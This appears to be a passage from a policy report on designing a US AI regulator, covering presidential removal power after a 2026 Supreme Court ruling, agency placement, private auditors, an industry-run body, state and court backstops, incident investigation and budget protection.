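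The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI plan in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. But it would give the regulator time to hire and train people if the first appropriation arrived early in those 18 months.

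## How an AI regulator could be structured

A president's appointees could still weaken an AI regulator from the inside, however Congress funds it. The traditional defense was removal protection, a law that lets the president dismiss an agency's leaders only for stated causes. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot give this protection to the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The same reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator that could make rules and punish companies.

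### Independence from the president

The law let the president remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats without accusing them of any of these. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

In the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who can answer for its use only if he can fire the people who use it for him. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners on the theory that their work resembled a legislature's or a court's. Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself, and sues them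 in federal court. A regulator that set safety standards for AI developers and fined those that broke them would do much the same.

The Court left some exceptions open. On the same day, it upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI agency would have no comparable history, as Mukunda points out in *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026).

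Congress may also set up independent agencies to help with its work. The opinion contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An office that tested AI models and reported to Congress, but could not give developers orders, would therefore have a better chance of keeping removal protection than a full regulator. This is only an inference, because the Court declined to define where executive power ends.

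If Congress protected AI commissioners from being fired by the president, the courts would probably strike down that protection and leave the agency with all its powers, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases. Legislators should therefore assume the president will control the agency when they choose its powers.

Roberts makes the best case against independence, arguing that when an agency uses its power badly, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". That matters for AI because a regulator could take away a product that many millions of people use. But presidential control does not always make it clear who is responsible. Transformer describes the decision to block Mythos and Fable as the result of a "war of influence" among officials, advisers and business leaders, and reporters had to piece together who had taken part.

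The opinion also argues that protected agencies were never free of politics, because distance from the president made them depend more on Congress. It quotes a 2001 article that makes the same point by Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent as a justice. If Kagan was right, independence could make the loop of failures and budget cuts more likely, since a president who cannot direct an agency has less reason to defend its budget.

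In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member commission that could investigate developers, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He sees a good case for making it independent but thinks Congress probably cannot do so, and he suggests that the president might instead publicly agree to dismiss members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, and the next president would not have to repeat it. It could still help with recruitment, and a president who broke it would have to explain why.

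Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to vote in favor, before a commission acts, which the Congressional Research Service lists as sturdier substitutes. If a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act and the president's party holds three seats, that party needs at least one vote from the other. But the president can now fire both minority members and leave their seats empty, which would leave the other three unable to act. This deadlock would stop every model release if developers need the commission's approval, but would allow every release if they can proceed unless the commission objects.

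It would be safer to require the extra vote only for decisions that weaken safety, such as repealing a standard. A deadlock would then leave the existing rules in force, and the commission could still issue an emergency order by a simple majority.

Senate confirmation would give legislators some influence over who leads the regulator. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the chief regulator, an under secretary, without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce, and suggests that the omission is probably a drafting accident. Even with a confirmation requirement, acting leaders can run an agency, as they have at the CFPB since February 2025.

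Protecting the technical staff may matter as much as protecting their leaders. Mukunda describes a new policy that lets the administration move about 50,000 career employees into a category with weaker protection from firing. Opponents are challenging it in court. If the policy survives, an evaluator could be fired for reporting that a favored company's model is unsafe. That risk would make it even harder to recruit researchers, who in Mukunda's example would have to leave a $1.5 million salary for a government salary of $150,000.

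Congress could at least protect the findings by passing a law that requires the regulator to publish a summary of every test within a fixed time and send the dangerous details to Congress in secret. Such a law would have made it much harder for officials to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must do their work.

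### Promoting and policing in one agency

The three main bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth. Some legislators worry that this purpose will conflict with safety. Congress and the president blamed a similar conflict after the worst oil spill in American history.

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. It took over its work from the US Geological Survey, which had struggled to combine science with collecting royalties from oil and gas companies. The new agency leased the seabed to drillers, collected the revenue and inspected the rigs. Politicians and GAO welcomed it.

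Congress almost abolished the agency a little over a decade later. Then a 1995 law encouraged drilling in deep water, and the agency set out to sign more leases and bring in more money. Congress and the industry were satisfied, according to a Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail*. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. Politicians who had recently praised the agency now blamed the disaster on its conflicting jobs, and the government split it into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue.

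Carrigan tested whether agencies with mixed missions perform worse. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office rated the performance of nearly every federal program. Carrigan matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score from 0 to 100. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 32% lower than agencies that only regulated and 17% lower than agencies that did not regulate. These gaps imply that agencies that only regulated scored about 22% higher than those that did not regulate, so regulation itself does not seem to lower the score.

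The ratings have weaknesses. The executive branch was grading its own programs, and a high score did not mean that an agency prevented disasters. Mixed agencies may also have harder jobs. Carrigan concludes that conflicting goals alone did not cause the oil spill and that a reorganized agency will not necessarily do better. The Minerals Management Service was itself created in an earlier attempt to separate conflicting jobs.

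The FAA's history also suggests that changing a regulator's legal mission may not remove the pressure to favor industry. Congress removed promoting aviation from the agency's legal duties in 1996, but two decades later its managers were still overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favor.

Separating oversight from other duties could also reduce the regulator's political support. Bringing in revenue helped protect the Minerals Management Service from abolition, and companies support the FAA and BIS partly because they need their approvals. An office that only looked for faults in AI models would have fewer allies in a budget fight, though those allies could also discourage it from finding faults. A licensing duty might be a better source of support than a duty to promote the industry, because companies that want quick decisions would have a reason to support the regulator's budget, and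 the regulator wouldn't have to try to increase their sales.

Moving the regulator to another department would create other conflicts. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, War and State. The Energy Department has national security expertise, but also a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department buys AI and has already fought with Anthropic over how it may use the company's models. A smaller change, proposed in the draft Great American AI Act, would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The officials who judge a model's safety could then report directly to the secretary and have no part in promoting exports. The office would also not have to rebuild its staff in another department.

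### Sharing the work

If one agency does all the work, its opponents only have to weaken that agency. Congress could give some of the work to private auditors, an industry body, the states or the courts. An agency can be weak because it has too few people or because its leaders refuse to act, and these arrangements differ in how well they work in each case.

| Who shares the work | If the agency loses staff | If its leaders refuse to act |
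|---|---|---|
| Licensed private auditors | Audits continue, with less checking of the auditors | Auditors' warnings may go nowhere |
| Industry-run body under the SEC | Testing continues with industry money | The body may be unable to enforce its findings |
| State regulators | State laws still apply unless Congress overrides them | States can act alone under their own laws |
| Courts, after a deadline | Cases continue after a delay | Cases continue after a delay |

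The July version of the FRONTIER Act relies heavily on private auditors. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor and let it see unredacted records at any time. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. If the secretary did not act, no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds.

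The developer would also choose and pay its auditor, which would put pressure on the auditor to be lenient. Boeing's designees felt similar pressure because they depended on the company whose work they approved. The bill would have GAO report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the industry, but a report cannot stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. If the regulator assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, they would not lose customers for being strict. Somebody would still have to act on the results, and according to Transformer, the Great American AI Act draft would require developers to have an auditor but not to follow its recommendations.

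Hashim and colleagues report that, without waiting for a law, the White House's "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. This could help build a pool of experienced auditors, but none of the bills that would license auditors has passed.

#### An industry-run body

In July the White House considered a regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that oversees brokers under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and the new regulator would also report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). Developers wanted more predictable treatment after the government's sudden moves against Anthropic and OpenAI.

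Three days before Bloomberg's report, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan. Companies would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and independent technical experts would review it for dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

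A body of this kind could pay industry salaries and would not need an annual appropriation. A president also could not include its employees in a government resignation program. But the SEC could still shrink its budget, as it did the PCAOB's, if Congress gave the SEC similar control over it.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three specialists, including former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, call the FINRA model reasonable but list several problems. Industry would fund the regulator, much as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from the industry, but even public members can have conflicts of interest that shift the board's priorities. The AI regulator would also have early access to every leading model, making it one of the world's most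 valuable targets for spies.

The specialists propose that money from outside the industry pay for the standards that define a safe model, and that developers pay for shared testing equipment. This would limit what companies could gain by threatening to withhold money, though they could still influence the standards through their expertise. The specialists also want the regulator to have guaranteed access to models, because if it needed a company's permission, it could examine only what the company let it see.

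Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but thinks it cannot replace public oversight. The Madoff case illustrates one reason, because another organization's records do not help if nobody at the public agency asks for them.

The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body for AI, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September the White House announced a looser agreement with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president emphasized working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

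#### States and courts

State governments have their own elections and budgets, so a hostile president cannot weaken all of them at once. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to set minimum federal standards and let states go further. Companies would prefer one set of rules, and even Mukunda, who wants strong regulation, says rules that vary by state would be a nightmare for them.

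Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could receive audit reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but states could not impose new duties on developers for reporting, audits or incidents related to catastrophic risk. If the federal regulator wrote weak rules, states could enforce only those rules. The three main bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, now leave stronger state laws in place, which makes the states a much better backup to the federal regulator.

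Most states lack the technical staff to evaluate a frontier model. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* proposes a federally funded network, based at the FTC, to help state attorneys general and courts. But since the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can remove the FTC's leaders at will, so a network based there could fail at the same time as the federal regulator. Several states could instead share a laboratory and split its cost.

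Asterisk also supports reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from 1972 to 1995. An office that works for Congress is a kind of independent body that the Supreme Court still allows. But Congress ended the old office by withdrawing its funding, so independence from the president did not protect it.

A deadline can let people go to court when an agency does nothing. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court. A hostile department could still issue a hurried and poorly reasoned decision on day 179, according to Asterisk, but it could not keep the employee out of court by never deciding.

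Congress could use the same device for auditors' warnings. For example, if the commerce secretary did not answer a warning within ten days, a state attorney general could ask a federal court to restrict the model. The secretary could still prevent this by rejecting the warning, but would have to give written reasons that Congress could examine. However, an attorney general could use a doubtful warning to win publicity or help a local company. Judges would also need to get independent technical advice quickly.

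Lawsuits over actual harm depend even less on a regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology says liability for severe harms would attach consequences to developers' other obligations, but that it is hard to turn this principle into a workable legal standard. Liability also comes too late for people a catastrophe has already hurt.

### Investigating a failure

After a failure, an agency has an interest in blaming its budget, and its opponents have an interest in blaming its managers. American transport has a separate investigator to settle such questions, the National Transportation Safety Board, which finds the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. The board does not write aviation rules or approve aircraft, so it can criticize the FAA without criticizing its own work, as it did after the battery fires on the Boeing 787.

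Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would report serious incidents to the same under secretary who writes the rules and licenses the auditors. That official might have to investigate their own mistakes. A separate investigator of AI incidents could also receive the reports and have a legal right to see both the developer's and the regulator's records. If its only job were to investigate and report to Congress, it would have a better chance than the regulator of keeping its leaders' legal protection from being fired without cause.

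AI incidents would be harder to investigate than aircraft crashes in one respect. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, but the evidence of an AI incident may consist of computer logs that only the developer holds and can delete. The law would have to require developers to preserve those logs and a copy of the model as it was at the time of the incident. The investigator would also compete with the regulator for the few available experts, so sharing CAISI's test equipment might make sense as long as the investigator kept its own staff.

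The investigator could also lose its staff, as the Treasury's internal watchdog did.

#### What a finding can change

An independent finding on why a regulator failed could change the budget debate by linking the cause to a remedy. If the regulator missed a danger because nobody on its staff understood biology, it needs biologists. If a manager ignored the biologists, the regulator needs a new manager. If the law did not let the regulator see the model, Congress needs to change the law. A legislator could still propose a budget cut in any of these cases, but would have to explain how the cut would fix the problem.

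There is some evidence that review findings influence Congress. After the joint review of the 737 MAX found that the FAA had too few specialists, Congress authorized a small amount of money to recruit people with the missing skills. House investigators had reached similar conclusions, so the authorization cannot be attributed to the review alone.

The other cases give less reason to hope that a finding will protect a budget. The inspector general's report on Madoff helped the SEC's critics argue against a larger budget. In 2013, just after the inspector general described weak management and vague rules at the IRS, the House committee proposed a budget cut that would have fixed neither. Two years later the inspector general blamed smaller budgets for the IRS's poor service, and the agency got extra money, but callers' complaints and a budget deal may explain that money better than the finding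 does. Auditors mainly blamed weak supervision for BIS's unfinished checks, but Senate appropriators still drafted a large budget increase.

In these cases, a finding seems to have affected what legislators asked an agency to fix more than how much money they gave it. A better test would compare similar failures with and without an independent investigation, but large failures are rare and Congress does not choose at random which ones to investigate.

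#### Matching duties to staff

Congress can also make a failure less likely by giving the regulator no more duties than its staff can perform. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, regardless of how many people are available to write them. The SEC faced a similar problem after Dodd-Frank.

A law could instead start the regulator's deadlines only after it has filled a set number of technical posts. A hostile leader could then avoid the duties by hiring nobody, so the law would also need a fixed final date. Every year, GAO could estimate how many people each duty requires, and the regulator could publish a list of the work it has postponed. Congress would then have to fund the work or remove the duty, or would at least find it harder to pretend that the work was getting done.

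Developers could argue that a regulator would exaggerate its needs. GAO's estimate would limit any exaggeration, and legislators could compare the regulator's costs with those of Britain's AISI.

#### Paying for repairs in stages

Legislators who want to link money to reform, as Jo Ann Emerson did with the SEC, could set repair milestones, which are specific improvements that an outside body checks before the agency receives its money from Congress. The House's similar 2013 plan to hold back some of the IRS's enforcement money would have given managers a clear target, but it would also have left auditors with less money in the meantime.

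Suppose an AI regulator with a $100 million budget misses a dangerous ability in a new model, and an investigator finds that the regulator had too few biology specialists and no reliable system for tracking warnings. Congress could hold back $10 million until the regulator fixed both problems, which is enough to pay about 22 people at the cost per employee derived from IFP's figures. Congress could instead leave the budget alone and offer $12 million more in three equal payments. The regulator would get the first payment at once to hire specialists, the second when GAO confirmed that the tracking system worked, and the third when its staff could find most of the flaws that an outside team had planted in test models.

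| | Regulator meets both milestones | Regulator meets neither |
|---|---|---|
| Congress holds back $10 million | $100 million | $90 million |
| Congress offers $12 million in stages | $112 million | $104 million |

Staged payments cost more, and critics could say that they reward failure. To limit this, Congress could offer extra money only to fix causes that the investigator traced to missing capacity. A manager's decision to ignore a warning, for example, would not qualify. The milestones should also measure results where possible, since an agency can hire 20 specialists and still give them the wrong work.

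The payments would give an agency a reason to cooperate with auditors, which the CFPB did not have when it declined to meet with auditors from GAO. But they would not persuade a leader who, like Russell Vought at the CFPB, wants the agency to shrink.

### Would protection also save a bad regulator?

Anything that makes a regulator's budget harder to cut could also protect a bad regulator. The Minerals Management Service had the support of Congress and the oil industry until the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, and it was still too slow to act on the problems at Silicon Valley Bank.

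But Congress can deal with a bad regulator without losing its staff, as it did with the Office of Thrift Supervision. The *Slaughter* ruling also makes it easier for a president to replace bad leaders. Inspectors and technical experts usually deserve more protection than leaders, because a new director can start within weeks, while BIS cannot quickly replace a licensing officer with ten years' experience.

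Regulators sometimes fail because of their staff. Guaranteeing the jobs of the SEC examiners who missed Madoff's fraud would not have helped. Protecting an AI regulator's total budget would therefore be better than protecting individual posts, because managers could then replace people who could not do the work.

The protection could also be temporary. A law might set a minimum budget for three years after a serious failure, which would give the investigator time to report and the regulator time to hire. After that, the minimum would expire unless the regulator had met its repair milestones. A later Congress could still repeal the minimum early, but legislators would have to vote openly for the cut instead of letting the budget shrink through inaction.

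Some legislators will conclude that an AI regulator does more harm than good even when it works as intended. They should try to repeal its duties. If they cut its staff and left the duties in place, developers would wait longer for decisions, and the regulator would be more likely to get those decisions wrong.
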